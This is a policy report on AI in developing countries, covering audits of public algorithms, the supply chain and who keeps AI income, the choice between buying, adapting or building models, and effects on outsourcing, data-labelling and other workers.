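Buenos Aires's face-recognition system could legally search only for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, brought a constitutional challenge, and the court ordered technical examinations. These showed that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. In 2022 the court declared the system unconstitutional. A test of how accurately the software matched faces might have missed the problem, because the main abuse was in whom officials chose to search for.

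Amnesty International could not finish its audit of Samagra Vedika in Telangana because it had no access to the system, so it published its method and human rights findings instead. Amnesty had money, technical help and a clear reason to investigate, but no court order or contract requiring the state or the supplier to cooperate.

### Is the shortage one of money or skill?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the lack of audits on missing funding and requirements, and say that people would learn to do audits if clients wanted them. Alternatively, audits may be lacking because poorer countries lack auditors, in which case money alone would mostly pay for foreign consultants or weak reports.

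The assessors' own work offers some support for the funding explanation. Every evaluation they describe began when a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay for it. They say all were small projects with modest budgets, but give no figures. Between 2022 and 2026 they also carried out thirteen lighter assessments in Africa, Asia and the Pacific with the German aid agency GIZ. The development teams willingly shared code, data and models, and in every system the assessors found risks that the teams could act on. For software that estimates coffee harvests in Uganda, for example, they advised representing women more fairly in the training data and removing farmers' identities before publication.

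Skilled local groups have also examined government systems without needing a laboratory that could test frontier models. A University of Buenos Aires team used a published description to work out how a system in Argentina's Salta province predicted teenage pregnancy, and found that its training data were contaminated. GobLab, at a university in Chile, has examined more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021. LibTech India has analysed tens of millions of payments under the country's rural employment scheme and documented delays and rejections by caste.

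Brazil's national AI plan suggests that governments sometimes lack money for AI audits because they choose to spend it on other things. The plan sets aside about 4.25 billion dollars for AI up to 2028, but less than 0.5 percent of that, or about 21 million dollars at most, is for oversight and governance.

Skilled people are also scarce. In an earlier survey of the auditing field, only 37 percent of self-described practitioners had ever taken part in an audit, and most of the known experts work in rich countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. That finding is less relevant to a welfare algorithm, which an able statistician could examine with the right data, but checking such algorithms and assessing frontier models draw on some of the same people.

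A legal requirement may not create much demand either. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software, but fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered had published one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard prefer the example of medical trials. When leading journals refused to publish unregistered trials from 2005, registrations tripled within two years. The journals could enforce their rule simply by rejecting a paper. But registering a trial is much easier than auditing an algorithm, so the comparison supports Galdon Clavell and Magaard's view of incentives more than their view of how fast skills would grow.

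The cases suggest that "funded demand" combines funding, access, and the power to publish or act on the results, and that a government can have some of these without the others. Amnesty had funding but no access. The child-welfare auditors had funding and access but could not make anyone publish their report. In Buenos Aires, a court provided access and had the power to act on the results. If a ministry or lender imposed a rule that funded audits without guaranteeing access and publication, it could produce many more reports that nobody reads.

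The auditors themselves call state capacity "the binding constraint" on acting on audit results. In their example, a landslide warning is useful only if someone can get it to the village and evacuate people. A ministry can hire a foreign auditor for a few weeks, but it needs its own judges, caseworkers and local officials to correct the system over the next ten years. A lack of demand is therefore a convincing explanation for the shortage of audits, but a much weaker one for the overall lack of institutional readiness.

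A fair test would require paid, published audits for some public systems but not for other, similar ones. After several years, researchers could compare how many faults officials had corrected and how many local people had learned to do audits. If the audits were published but the faults remained, a lack of money for auditors would not have been the main problem.

### Where public AI has worked

India has used AI to help screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, this saved thousands of people from losing their sight, because an existing network of clinics made sure patients received treatment. The number saved is harder to establish than the number screened, because it depends on how many people would have found treatment anyway. Even so, this is strong evidence that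 public AI can do a lot of good in a country with too few specialists.

The screening avoided several of the problems in the child-welfare system. It looked for a disease that a doctor could confirm, whereas that system used an administrative decision as a proxy for harm. A false alarm normally led to another examination. The people running the programme could also use the clinics to check whether its predictions were right. Patients could benefit before India had solved the general problem of governing AI.

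The UN panel found the same pattern elsewhere in health care. AI had measurable benefits where clinics could already refer and treat patients and where translation into local languages was reliable. Purpose-built software can help health workers record cases and decide which patients to refer. In education, good results came from tools designed around teaching and from well-prepared teachers. About a third of teachers used AI in 2024, but only around 40 percent had received training in it.

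Other promising services have less evidence behind them. The Dominican Republic runs a chatbot called SARA that helps women facing violence find shelters, legal support and an emergency line. Adams and colleagues present it as a rare case of a government acting to protect women from gender-based harm. To find out whether it works, someone would have to check whether the women who used it reached a shelter with a free bed.

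The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said at the launch of the panel's report that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist" (United Nations press release, 2026). If he is right, AI could widen the gap between well-run and badly run clinics in the same country, as well as the gap between countries. The panel compares AI to electricity, which clearly raised productivity only decades after it reached factories, because owners first had to redesign them. Early disappointments therefore do not prove that poorer countries should avoid public AI.

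A government's existing institutions affect where it should begin using AI. A health ministry with working eye clinics but no algorithm inspectors could reasonably start with AI eye screening, record every missed case and false alarm, and train its first inspectors on those records. Starting with a system that removes people from welfare lists would be much riskier, because the people it harmed might have no clinic, caseworker or court to notice the mistake.

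## Who keeps the income that AI creates?

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, own the most valuable parts of the AI supply chain and are well placed to keep most of what customers pay. Developing countries earn money by supplying minerals, electronics and applications, and by using AI to produce more. Using AI could bring them the largest gains, but a country can also lose income when AI replaces work it sells abroad. The outcome depends largely on who gets the savings and what the displaced workers do next.

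### From the mine to the user

A bank in Accra that pays for a foreign model also pays indirectly for data centres and for chips made from minerals mined on several continents. The table shows this supply chain. Its figures come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), except those for India, which come from CSIS.

| Stage | Who gets paid | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
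| Minerals | Mining and processing companies, miners, governments | China produces 99 percent of gallium and 69 percent of rare earths; the Democratic Republic of Congo produces 52 percent of tantalum |
| Chips | Designers, factories, equipment makers | Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most chips used to train AI |
| Data centres | Owners, builders, electricity suppliers | Five American companies will spend a projected $775 billion in 2026 |
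| Models | Model companies and their staff | Mostly American and Chinese companies |
| Applications | Software companies and installers | Widespread, with more than 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries |
| Data | Companies that collect data, workers who label it | India generates about a fifth of the world's data but has 3 percent of data-centre capacity |
| Use | Businesses that produce more or cut costs | About 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, against 0.7 percent in low-income countries |

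Projected spending on data centres and other equipment is more than Argentina's annual output. These figures show which companies and countries are in a strong position, but none of them measures profit, so they don't show how much income each one keeps.

Export figures can be an especially misleading measure of the income a country keeps. Low- and middle-income countries sold about a third of the world's exports of AI-related goods in 2024, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. If a Mexican factory imports $90,000 of chips and parts and assembles them into a server worth $100,000, Mexico records $100,000 of exports but adds only $10,000 of value, some of which may be profit for a foreign owner.

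Data centres raise a similar problem. They accounted for more than a fifth of the world's foreign investment in new projects in 2025, and Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten largest recipients. The World Bank says these projects bring in foreign exchange, but economists disagree about how many jobs they create. The host country must also supply land, water and a lot of electricity.

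The market for AI applications is easier to enter. Of the start-ups in the table, 84 percent adapt existing technology for businesses or consumers, while fewer than 1 percent work on advancing AI itself. A Ghanaian company that sells the bank a loan-processing tool can keep its margin and pay local engineers, but it will usually owe fees to a foreign model company or cloud provider.

Danish (2026), a researcher at the South Centre, warns in *AI and the Global South* that poorer countries could become locked into supplying data and cheap labour while the financial returns go elsewhere. Users may still benefit in ways that do not appear as wages, profits or taxes. A farmer who gets good, free advice about a crop disease is better off even if the company that built the service pays nothing to her government.

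### Why owners may gain most

Many AI businesses have increasing returns to scale, meaning that their average costs fall as they grow. A company has to build a model before it can serve anyone, but it can then spread that cost over all its users:

Average cost per user = (cost of building the model ÷ number of users) + cost of serving one user

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build and $5 a year to run for each user. The first-year cost is $105 per user with 10 million users and $15 per user with 100 million. To break even that year, a company with 10 million users would have to charge seven times as much as a rival with 100 million.

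Building at this scale is expensive. The hardware for Colossus, a supercomputer owned by the American company xAI, cost an estimated $7 billion by June 2025. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each costs at least $220 million. Large companies also get more data from their users, and their staff learn by doing. Specialists and investors then gather around them, which makes it harder for newcomers elsewhere to catch up.

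The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* concludes that those who produce and own AI technology capture most of the gains. It adds that a national government can tax winners to help losers at home, but no established global institution does this between countries on a large scale.

Competitors can force a company with low costs to pass its savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit. The price of processing a million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with a model as capable as the first ChatGPT model fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later. Between 2018 and 2024, at least 94 companies released foundation models, which are general models that others use to build applications. If the owners of AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars and then compete on price, much of the benefit could go to users, including those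 in Accra.

That competition may not last. The largest companies increasingly sell chips, cloud services and models together. This can make AI cheaper and easier to use, but it can also tie customers to one supplier and keep out rivals that offer only one of the products. *Digital Progress and Trends* describes the danger as a "winner-takes-most" market, in which a supplier can raise prices once customers have few alternatives.

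### When an exporter replaces its workers

In a hypothetical example, an outsourcing firm in a developing country earns $1.5 million a year from a foreign client. It pays $1 million in wages, and its local owners keep the other $0.5 million. The firm then replaces all its workers with an imported AI service that costs $0.2 million, saving $0.8 million. The example leaves out taxes and other costs for now.

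| Millions of dollars a year | Before AI | With AI, same price | With AI, client takes the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Workers receive | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign AI supplier receives | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Local owners keep | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| National income from the firm | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

If the price stays the same, national income from the firm falls by only $0.2 million, but all the remaining income goes to the owners. If the client takes the whole saving, the owners earn the same as before and national income falls by $1 million. Between these cases, national income in millions of dollars is 1.3 − 0.8*s*, where *s* is the share of the saving that the client takes.

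The AI supplier receives the same $0.2 million in both cases, so most of the country's loss in the second case goes to the client, and a tax on foreign AI companies would recover little of it. Competition probably determines how much the client can take. If rival firms in Manila and Bangalore can buy the same AI service, the client can ask all of them for a lower price. The client could also buy the service directly, and the country would then earn nothing from the contract.

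The example's biggest omission is the workers' next jobs. Suppose they find new work that adds $0.5 million a year to national income. The total would then be $1.8 million if the firm kept its price, which is more than the $1.5 million before it adopted AI, but only $1 million if the client received the saving. To restore the original total, the workers would need to produce new income worth 20 percent of their old wages in the first case and 100 percent in the second, not counting income from jobs they took from other people.

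The firm might also win more business by charging less. If the client kept the full saving on each contract, the firm would need three times as much work to bring national income back to $1.5 million. It might instead keep its staff and use AI to help them do more. But if foreigners owned the firm, its profits would leave the country too. The example also leaves out the shops and landlords that depend on the workers' spending.

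Research cited by the World Bank variously finds that AI increases the services rich countries buy from developing ones, has no measurable effect on these purchases, or displaces outsourced work on online platforms. The effect on jobs may therefore differ greatly between a call centre and a software company.

### Buying, adapting or building AI

Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN scientific panel's November 2026 brief on capacity-building describes three routes to AI capacity: using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building new ones. The panel said the choice should depend on the problem, the available resources and national priorities. All three routes require data, suitable computing power, skills and working institutions.

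**Buying a service** is usually the quickest way to start, and it lets a small ministry avoid the cost of building a data centre. But the fee leaves the country, and a price rise or a foreign government's export restriction could interrupt access. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) puts three providers' share of large-scale use by American businesses at about 88 percent, counting use through software connections to the models. The paper's author works for an AI company and argues for open-weight models. Customers in such a concentrated market have reason to negotiate a right to move their data and change suppliers.

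Buying also does little for people who are offline. A clinic without a reliable connection would benefit more from a power line than from a cheaper model. Danish cites ITU figures showing that only 23 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94 percent in high-income countries.

**Adapting an open-weight model** keeps more of the work in the country. The UN panel said countries can adapt language models at modest cost by combining open models with rented computing power and carefully selected local data. A Kenyan company could adapt one for farmers and sell the service to several counties, earning money that would otherwise be spent on a foreign application. It would still need engineers to maintain the system, and chips or a cloud service to run it.

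The supply of open models is another weakness. Open models fell from 56 percent of newly released "notable" models in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025, although the share barely changed in the final year. These shares don't measure the models' quality. Meta released several strong open models before moving towards proprietary ones. A company or ministry can keep using an older open model, but for fraud detection or cyberdefence it may need a newer one to keep up with attackers.

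**Building models or data centres** offers the most control and costs the most. Danish reports a projection that countries will allocate about $1.3 trillion by 2030 to "sovereign AI", meaning domestic data centres, models, supply chains and skilled workers. Most of them would still not be independent, because their data centres would probably use imported chips.

Public debt makes this route especially risky. Grigorian, writing for the Center for Global development, a Washington think tank, warns that governments often measure the full budgetary effects of AI industrial policy poorly. A government that borrowed $500 million at 8 percent interest to build a data centre would owe $40 million a year in interest before it paid for staff, electricity or replacement chips. Tax breaks for a foreign investor require no loan, but they still lose the government revenue if the investor would have come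 anyway. Neighbouring countries could share a facility, though they would have to agree on who pays and who uses it first.

Malaysia took a slower route into more valuable work. Its companies spent decades assembling, testing and packaging chips and making less advanced ones. In 2025 the company SkyeChip launched the country's first home-grown advanced AI chip design. Machines for making older kinds of chips cost between $5 million and $90 million, far less than those for the most advanced chips. Most low-income countries would still find it hard to copy Malaysia because they lack its suppliers and experienced workforce.

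### Taxes, minerals and local data

A country can also try to keep more income without owning a model. For example, it could tax foreign companies on their digital advertising or use of data, or on the AI services they sell to local customers. A 3 percent tax on $100 million of AI services would raise up to $3 million a year. But if the companies raised their prices to cover the tax, local businesses would pay it.

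The *Digital Progress and Trends* report calls such taxes potentially significant but lists several weaknesses. Governments have to define what they are taxing and trace sales across borders, and a country acting alone may start a trade dispute. Many poorer countries also have weak tax offices. A foreign company's invoices may be easier to tax than its profits, because a tax inspector can see an invoice, while a multinational can move profits more easily.

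AI could also weaken existing taxes. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* argues that government revenue will fall as labour's share of production falls, unless governments find new ways to tax capital. The outsourcing firm shows how this could happen. If the government taxed wages at 20 percent and profits at 25 percent, it would collect $325,000 before the firm adopted AI. It would collect the same amount afterwards if the price held, because tax on the higher profits would replace the lost tax on wages. If the client took the saving through a lower price, tax revenue would fall to $125,000. The main problem would then be a smaller tax base, which raising the rate could not fully make up for.

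**Bargaining with minerals** gives some countries another source of income. The ministers from Congo and South Africa who spoke in New York in September wanted more from their minerals than the price of raw ore. A government can charge royalties, require companies to process minerals locally, or restrict exports until a buyer builds a plant.

Having the ore for a chip material does not ensure that a country can produce the material. Gallium, which is used in high-performance chips, is a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Guinea has the world's largest bauxite reserves but sent 81.5 percent of its bauxite exports to China in 2022. Indonesia banned bauxite exports in 2023 to encourage processing at home, yet China still produced 99 percent of the world's gallium in 2025. The ban may have helped Indonesia produce more aluminium, and two years is a short time to build an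 industry.

Congo has a stronger position in tantalum because it mines just over half the world's supply. But Rwanda and Nigeria together mine almost another third, so buyers have alternatives if the Congolese price rises. Processing also needs roads, ports and dependable electricity. If a government borrows to build these and mineral prices then fall, it still owes the debt. Other industries buy much more of minerals such as copper and cobalt than the AI industry does, so an AI company may have little influence over the price a country receives for them.

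**Owning local data** may be a better investment for countries without large mineral reserves or much money. The UN panel found that data and the rules governing them have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. Recordings of a local language, for example, could help one company build a telephone service for farmers and another build a tool for nurses. A regulator could use a separate set of recordings to test both products.

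UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by a network of UN innovation staff, says countries can use test sets developed with native speakers to check how well a model works in their languages. Native speakers could therefore help a country both earn money from AI and test it, which makes language data unusually useful for institutional readiness.

A country may find it hard to charge much for its data. A company that has already copied them has little reason to pay again, and it can often train a general model on data from elsewhere. Local data are harder to replace when a company wants to sell a product designed for that country, such as a malaria tool suited to its clinics. A government also needs people's permission to use sensitive records, and an authority that can stop a ministry from selling them carelessly. Storing data inside the country does not by itself give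 the public any income.

### Could cheap adoption matter more than ownership?

The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, thinks developing countries can gain a great deal from AI. He says they "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit (World Bank, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*, 2026). He recommends adapting small, cheap tools to improve medicine, education, courts and advice to farmers.

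Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year and spends $200 million of it on imported AI. If the AI raises output by 1 percent, the country gains $1 billion, or $800 million after fees. Owning the technology would save the country at most $200 million a year, minus the cost of building and running it. A poor country could therefore lose more by delaying useful AI than by paying foreign companies for it.

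The income from AI depends on whether it raises output, and there is little direct evidence on this from firms in developing countries. Studies in China have found that AI raised firms' productivity, especially in large firms and those that were already productive. In a test in Kenya, an AI business adviser helped small businesses that had been doing well but worsened results for those that had been struggling. The weaker businesses were more likely to follow generic advice even when it did not suit them, while the stronger ones asked for more specific help.

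In a World Bank survey covering India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, firms expected AI to raise output by 11 percent over three years with the same number of workers. American firms expected 7 percent. These are forecasts, and the survey covered only formal businesses with at least five workers, which excludes most street traders and small farms. A study of 12,000 European firms found that adopting AI had raised output per worker by 4 percent on average.

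The World Bank estimates that, at current levels of use, AI will raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in emerging and developing ones. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to lower adoption in emerging and developing economies and the rest to their having fewer jobs where AI is useful. This supports Gill's case for faster adoption, though the Kenyan results suggest that access alone could also widen the gap between strong and weak businesses.

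Ownership matters more where a few suppliers can raise their prices or where AI replaces a country's exports. A country that imports AI to help its nurses needs its own model much less than one whose main export is work that foreign clients could give to AI. The *Digital Progress and Trends* report recommends different approaches for different countries: the least prepared can start with ready-made services, those with some skills can adapt models, and the most advanced can also try to build their own.

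## What is AI doing to workers in developing countries?

AI has slowed hiring for some office jobs in developing countries, but it has not caused mass unemployment. Philippine outsourcing firms are still adding staff, though they have sharply cut their growth plans. Most people in poorer countries farm, trade or do manual work, which generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) affects much less. But the jobs at risk are among the best available to young, educated people, and few governments have rules or insurance to protect workers who lose them.

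### What exposure estimates measure

An occupation is exposed to AI if AI could do, or help with, many of its tasks. Exposure measures what is technically possible, not whether anyone has lost a job or earned more.

The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) and the Polish research institute NASK built an index of occupations' exposure to generative AI in 2025. They took nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations and scored how far it could automate each one, with help from experts, AI models and a survey of 1,640 workers. For each occupation, they then calculated the average score and how much the scores varied.

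Suppose a clerk has four tasks that score 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, while an office manager's tasks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. AI could take over most of the clerk's job, but the manager would still have to do about half of hers. High scores with little variation therefore suggest automation, while moderate scores that vary a lot suggest that AI would help the worker.

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) applied this index to 135 countries that together have 67 percent of the world's workers. Where a country lacked detailed data, the paper used scores from a similar country. The World Bank has since published separate estimates for jobs at risk and jobs that AI could improve.

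| Share of jobs | High-income countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed in any way (ILO, 2025) | 34% | 25% in upper-middle-income, 20% in lower-middle-income and 11% in low-income countries |
| Exposed in any way (Gmyrek and colleagues, March 2026) | About 32% | About 15% in low-income countries |
| At risk of automation (World Bank, August 2026) | 14.2% | 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries |
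| Could become notably more productive (World Bank, August 2026) | 18.7% | 16.2% in low- and middle-income countries |

The two estimates for low-income countries differ by four percentage points, so they are rough. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, treats the 2025 figures as an upper limit on the jobs that AI could affect. They could still prove too low, because the scores are based on jobs and AI tools at one point in time. The World Bank projects that more than half of jobs in low- and middle-income countries could be exposed by 2035 if AI spreads to routine physical work. Its more moderate scenario puts the share at 25 percent.

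### Why low exposure can mean small gains

The World Bank estimates that poorer countries have less than a third of the automation risk of rich countries and almost as many jobs that AI could improve. But Gmyrek and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that workers there will get those improvements.

The first is internet access. Shop assistants could use AI to manage stock or answer customers' questions, but only 4.3 percent of them are online in Guinea-Bissau, compared with nearly all in Poland. Office workers are much better connected. In low-income countries, 72 percent of the graduates whose jobs are at high risk of automation have internet access. AI could therefore replace a bookkeeper in Guinea-Bissau before it helps a shop assistant there.

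These figures mostly describe access at home or for personal use, so they may not count workers who share a shop owner's phone. A worker can also lose a job to AI without being online, if a client abroad buys an AI service instead.

The second reason is that people with the same job title do different work in different countries. Using skills surveys from 46 countries, the researchers found that workers in poorer countries do less analysis and problem-solving, even in highly exposed occupations. An index based on Polish tasks therefore probably overstates how much AI would help or disrupt them. But many of the surveys in poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016, and the researchers partly estimated what people did at work from how they used computers. Some of the difference may have disappeared since then.

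Women face a higher risk of automation than men. In upper-middle-income countries, about 10 percent of working women hold high-risk jobs, compared with 6 percent of working men. Clerical work helped many women in today's rich countries enter paid employment, so losing it could deprive women in poorer countries of an opportunity they have only begun to use.

### What has happened to hiring

Most measured effects of AI on workers in developing countries come from studies that compare job adverts from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The World Bank describes these studies in its 2026 report.

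| Place | What researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 84 economies, half of them high-income | Online adverts from 2021 to 2025 for roles that AI can easily replace | A clear fall in rich countries, and a much smaller, statistically insignificant one elsewhere |
| South Asia | Adverts from 196,202 firms | A fall of 1.6 percent associated with greater exposure to AI, with larger effects in firms that had more foreign links |
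| South Asia | Adverts for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace | About 20 percent fewer each month |
| China | Online adverts from 2018 to 2024 | Losses concentrated in entry-level, well-paid and highly educated jobs, especially in large, richer cities |

The two South Asian results are compatible because a large fall in a few occupations can make little difference to overall hiring. They also fit the idea that AI affects firms with foreign clients or owners first.

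Job adverts are an imperfect measure of employment. A firm may advertise less because fewer people are leaving, and most informal employers never advertise online. Interest rates were also rising when ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back, so AI may not explain the whole fall. The South Asian data end in early 2025, so they don't cover the effects of newer tools. None of these studies measures pay, and there is little direct evidence on how AI has changed wages in developing countries.

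### Outsourcing in the Philippines and India

The Philippine outsourcing industry, which answers calls and processes documents for foreign companies, employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to the Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The column reports that jobs are still growing but identifies entry-level work as the weak point. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) cites an industry group's figure of 1.68 million full-time staff in contact centres alone, up 4 percent.

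Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees this growth as evidence against mass displacement. He argues that AI makes each call cheaper, so companies pay for more calls (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

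Employment falls if demand grows more slowly than productivity. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by an average of about 14 percent. If every agent in an industry improved by that much at once, clients would have to buy 14 percent more service to keep the same number of people employed. Philippine outsourcing revenue grew by about 5 percent in 2025. At that rate, and with steady prices, demand could absorb the improvement in about three years.

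Slok also points out that Philippine unemployment fell from 9 percent in 2021 to about 5 percent in July 2026. This is weaker evidence, because the country was still recovering from the pandemic in 2021 and a former call-centre agent who now sells food on the street counts as employed.

In July 2026, IBPAP, the main association of the Philippine outsourcing industry, cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million (Zapanta, *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*). That is 360,000 to 650,000 fewer jobs than it had planned. At the low end, the industry would employ fewer people than it did in 2025.

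IBPAP blames the lower target on slower investment decisions and competition from countries including Egypt, Colombia, South Africa and Vietnam, as well as on AI. Some of the missing Philippine jobs may therefore appear in other developing countries. US restrictions on offshore call centres could take away more of the work for reasons unrelated to AI. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) describes how India and the Philippines were preparing to resist such restrictions.

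Revenue is also growing faster than employment. Nearshore Americas, a trade publication, reports that revenue grew by 9.2 percent and employment by 8.2 percent in 2023. IBPAP forecasts that revenue will grow by 5.3 percent in 2026, and its staffing figures imply that employment will grow by about 3 percent. Firms may be using AI to get more work from each person, though a move into better-paid services would produce the same pattern.

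IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, says that firms have found other jobs for the entry-level staff affected by AI trials. But a worker in Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* says his firm froze outside hiring while it automated reports, moved people between departments, and then laid some off without replacing them. Both accounts could be true of the industry. Even when a firm moves its existing staff instead of dismissing them, a hiring freeze takes away jobs that school leavers would have filled.

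Workers who keep their jobs may find the work easier. *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) reports from Davao City that AI helps outsourcing workers reply faster and write better English. The same workers complain of low wages and demanding shifts, and fear that AI will eventually replace them.

India faces similar pressure. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) describes automation starting to take over tasks in both countries. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) cites a forecast that India will lose perhaps half a million outsourcing jobs over three years. The fall in South Asian job adverts is better evidence of what has already happened.

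### Labelling data and moderating content

AI also creates work. Data labellers mark up the images, recordings and text that models learn from, and content moderators remove violent or abusive material from online platforms. Many of them work in Kenya and other African countries for contractors that serve foreign technology companies.

The main complaint is about working conditions. Adams and colleagues cite reports of low pay, traumatic material, intense productivity targets, poor mental-health support and few ways to organise. One of their sources, a 2026 study of African moderators, examines how the way the work is structured damages mental health, in addition to the harm done by the content. These reports show that serious harm occurs, but not how many workers it affects.

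There is no reliable count of workers who label data. World Bank research estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers, but this includes designers, translators and many others who never label data.

Kenya wants outsourcing to create a million jobs in five years and has invested in content moderation, data labelling and call centres. AI Frontiers warns that AI could automate these jobs. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) adds that labelling rarely leads to better-paid work in AI. Kenya could therefore accept poor working conditions to build an industry that does not last.

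### Small firms and farmers

In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. AI is more likely to advise these workers through their phones than to replace them.

The World Bank surveyed 3,813 formal firms with at least five workers in six developing countries. About 20 percent had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34 percent in the United States. Even among Nigerian firms that kept mostly handwritten records, 21 percent used AI in some form. Few firms expected AI to reduce their staff over the next three years.

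Good advice about using AI may matter as much as the software. In a study of start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, an accelerator programme told some firms how others had used AI successfully. This increased adoption by 44 percent and almost doubled revenues. Start-ups in such a programme already have unusual support, so market traders are unlikely to see the same gains. The Kenyan trial in which an AI adviser helped strong businesses and harmed weak ones better illustrates what could go wrong.

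For farmers, some of the most striking results come from technology simpler than AI. Rethink Priorities found in earlier research that text-message weather services had raised yields by up to 66 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. That figure is the best result, not the average, and it doesn't measure what AI would add. AI could make the forecasts more accurate, but farmers would still have to trust the advice and be able to afford to act on it, for example by buying seed for a different crop.

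### The development ladder

South Korea's income per person rose from $67 in 1953 to $33,000 in 2020, before adjusting for inflation. Its companies began with simple exports such as textiles, then moved into heavy industry and electronics. Economists call this route the development ladder. A poor country uses low wages to win export orders, and its workers and managers learn skills that let them make more valuable products.

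AI Frontiers argues that AI could remove the lower rungs in three ways:

- AI could do the call-centre and back-office work that many countries hoped would replace factory jobs.
- Automated factories could need more capital than a poor country can raise, so low wages would no longer win orders.
- Export industries with fewer workers would teach skills to fewer people.

Factories matter especially to countries with weak institutions. Rethink Priorities points out that productivity in manufacturing has tended to catch up with the richest countries even where institutions were poor, which is much less true of farming or most services. But this route was already narrowing before generative AI. Between 1990 and 2018, the catching-up was concentrated in small groups of formal firms, and in many countries people left farming for informal services instead of factories. AI could make this worse, but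 it would be only part of the cause.

The wide gap in ChatGPT use between richer and poorer countries suggests that companies in poorer countries adopt AI slowly. Slow adoption protects a clerk who works for a local employer, but it does much less for a call-centre worker in Manila whose client in New York decides whether to use AI.

Low wages also give workers some protection from being replaced by AI. Filipino call-centre workers earn between about 243 and 1,948 dollars a month, while the American average is 2,866 dollars, according to Rogelberg. Suppose an AI service could do one person's work for 1,000 dollars a month. A company would save money by replacing an average American worker but lose money by replacing a Filipino who earns 500. If the price fell to 200 dollars, replacing either worker would save money. Falling prices can therefore remove this protection quickly, even if AI doesn't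 improve.

Falling costs also create new exports. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 percent, and better translation could let people sell services to countries whose language they do not speak. The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could increase world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040. New jobs in AI itself are less evenly spread across countries. In early 2025, the share of jobs requiring AI skills was more than five times as high in rich countries as in middle-income ones.

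Most people in poor countries work informally, outside the jobs that AI threatens. This limits the immediate damage, but it does not give those people a way to become richer. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019 (World Bank). A country could therefore lose much of its future growth even if hardly any of its citizens lost their jobs.

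The ladder argument is therefore a serious warning about entry-level services, where hiring has already weakened. It is much more speculative for factories, and AI Frontiers itself says it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effects on manufacturing.

### Why weak institutions make job losses worse

A call-centre worker who loses her job in a country with unemployment insurance can spend several months looking for work that uses her skills. Without insurance, she takes whatever she can find within weeks, perhaps selling phone credit. Her country then loses the value of her training, and the people already selling phone credit have another competitor.

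The second case is more typical of poorer countries, where social insurance covers few workers. Informal workers usually pay no insurance contributions and have no written contract, so a court may struggle to establish that they had a job. Some countries also have few formal jobs for people to move into. Youth unemployment exceeds 25 percent in parts of the Middle East and North Africa. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have all tried to become service exporters.

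Labour laws also need inspectors to enforce them. Suppose a ministry has 200 inspectors who each visit three workplaces a week, 48 weeks a year. They would make 28,800 visits annually. In a country with 900,000 workplaces, they would reach each one about once every 31 years on average. Few inspectors would know how to examine the software that sets a worker's targets.

A country that loses export income to AI also has less tax revenue to support displaced workers, just when more of them need help.

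### Training without protection

Governments have done more to prepare workers for AI than to protect them from it. Adams and colleagues found reskilling policies in 72 of the 135 countries in their index, but AI-related labour protections in only 39. They found evidence of government action on fewer than half of these protections.

AI-related labour protections are least common where much of the outsourced work is done. About 78 percent of European countries have them, compared with 43 percent in South and Central America, 13 percent in Asia and Oceania, 5 percent in Africa and none in the Caribbean. These figures count only rules that deal with AI, so ordinary labour law may still protect some workers in countries without such rules.

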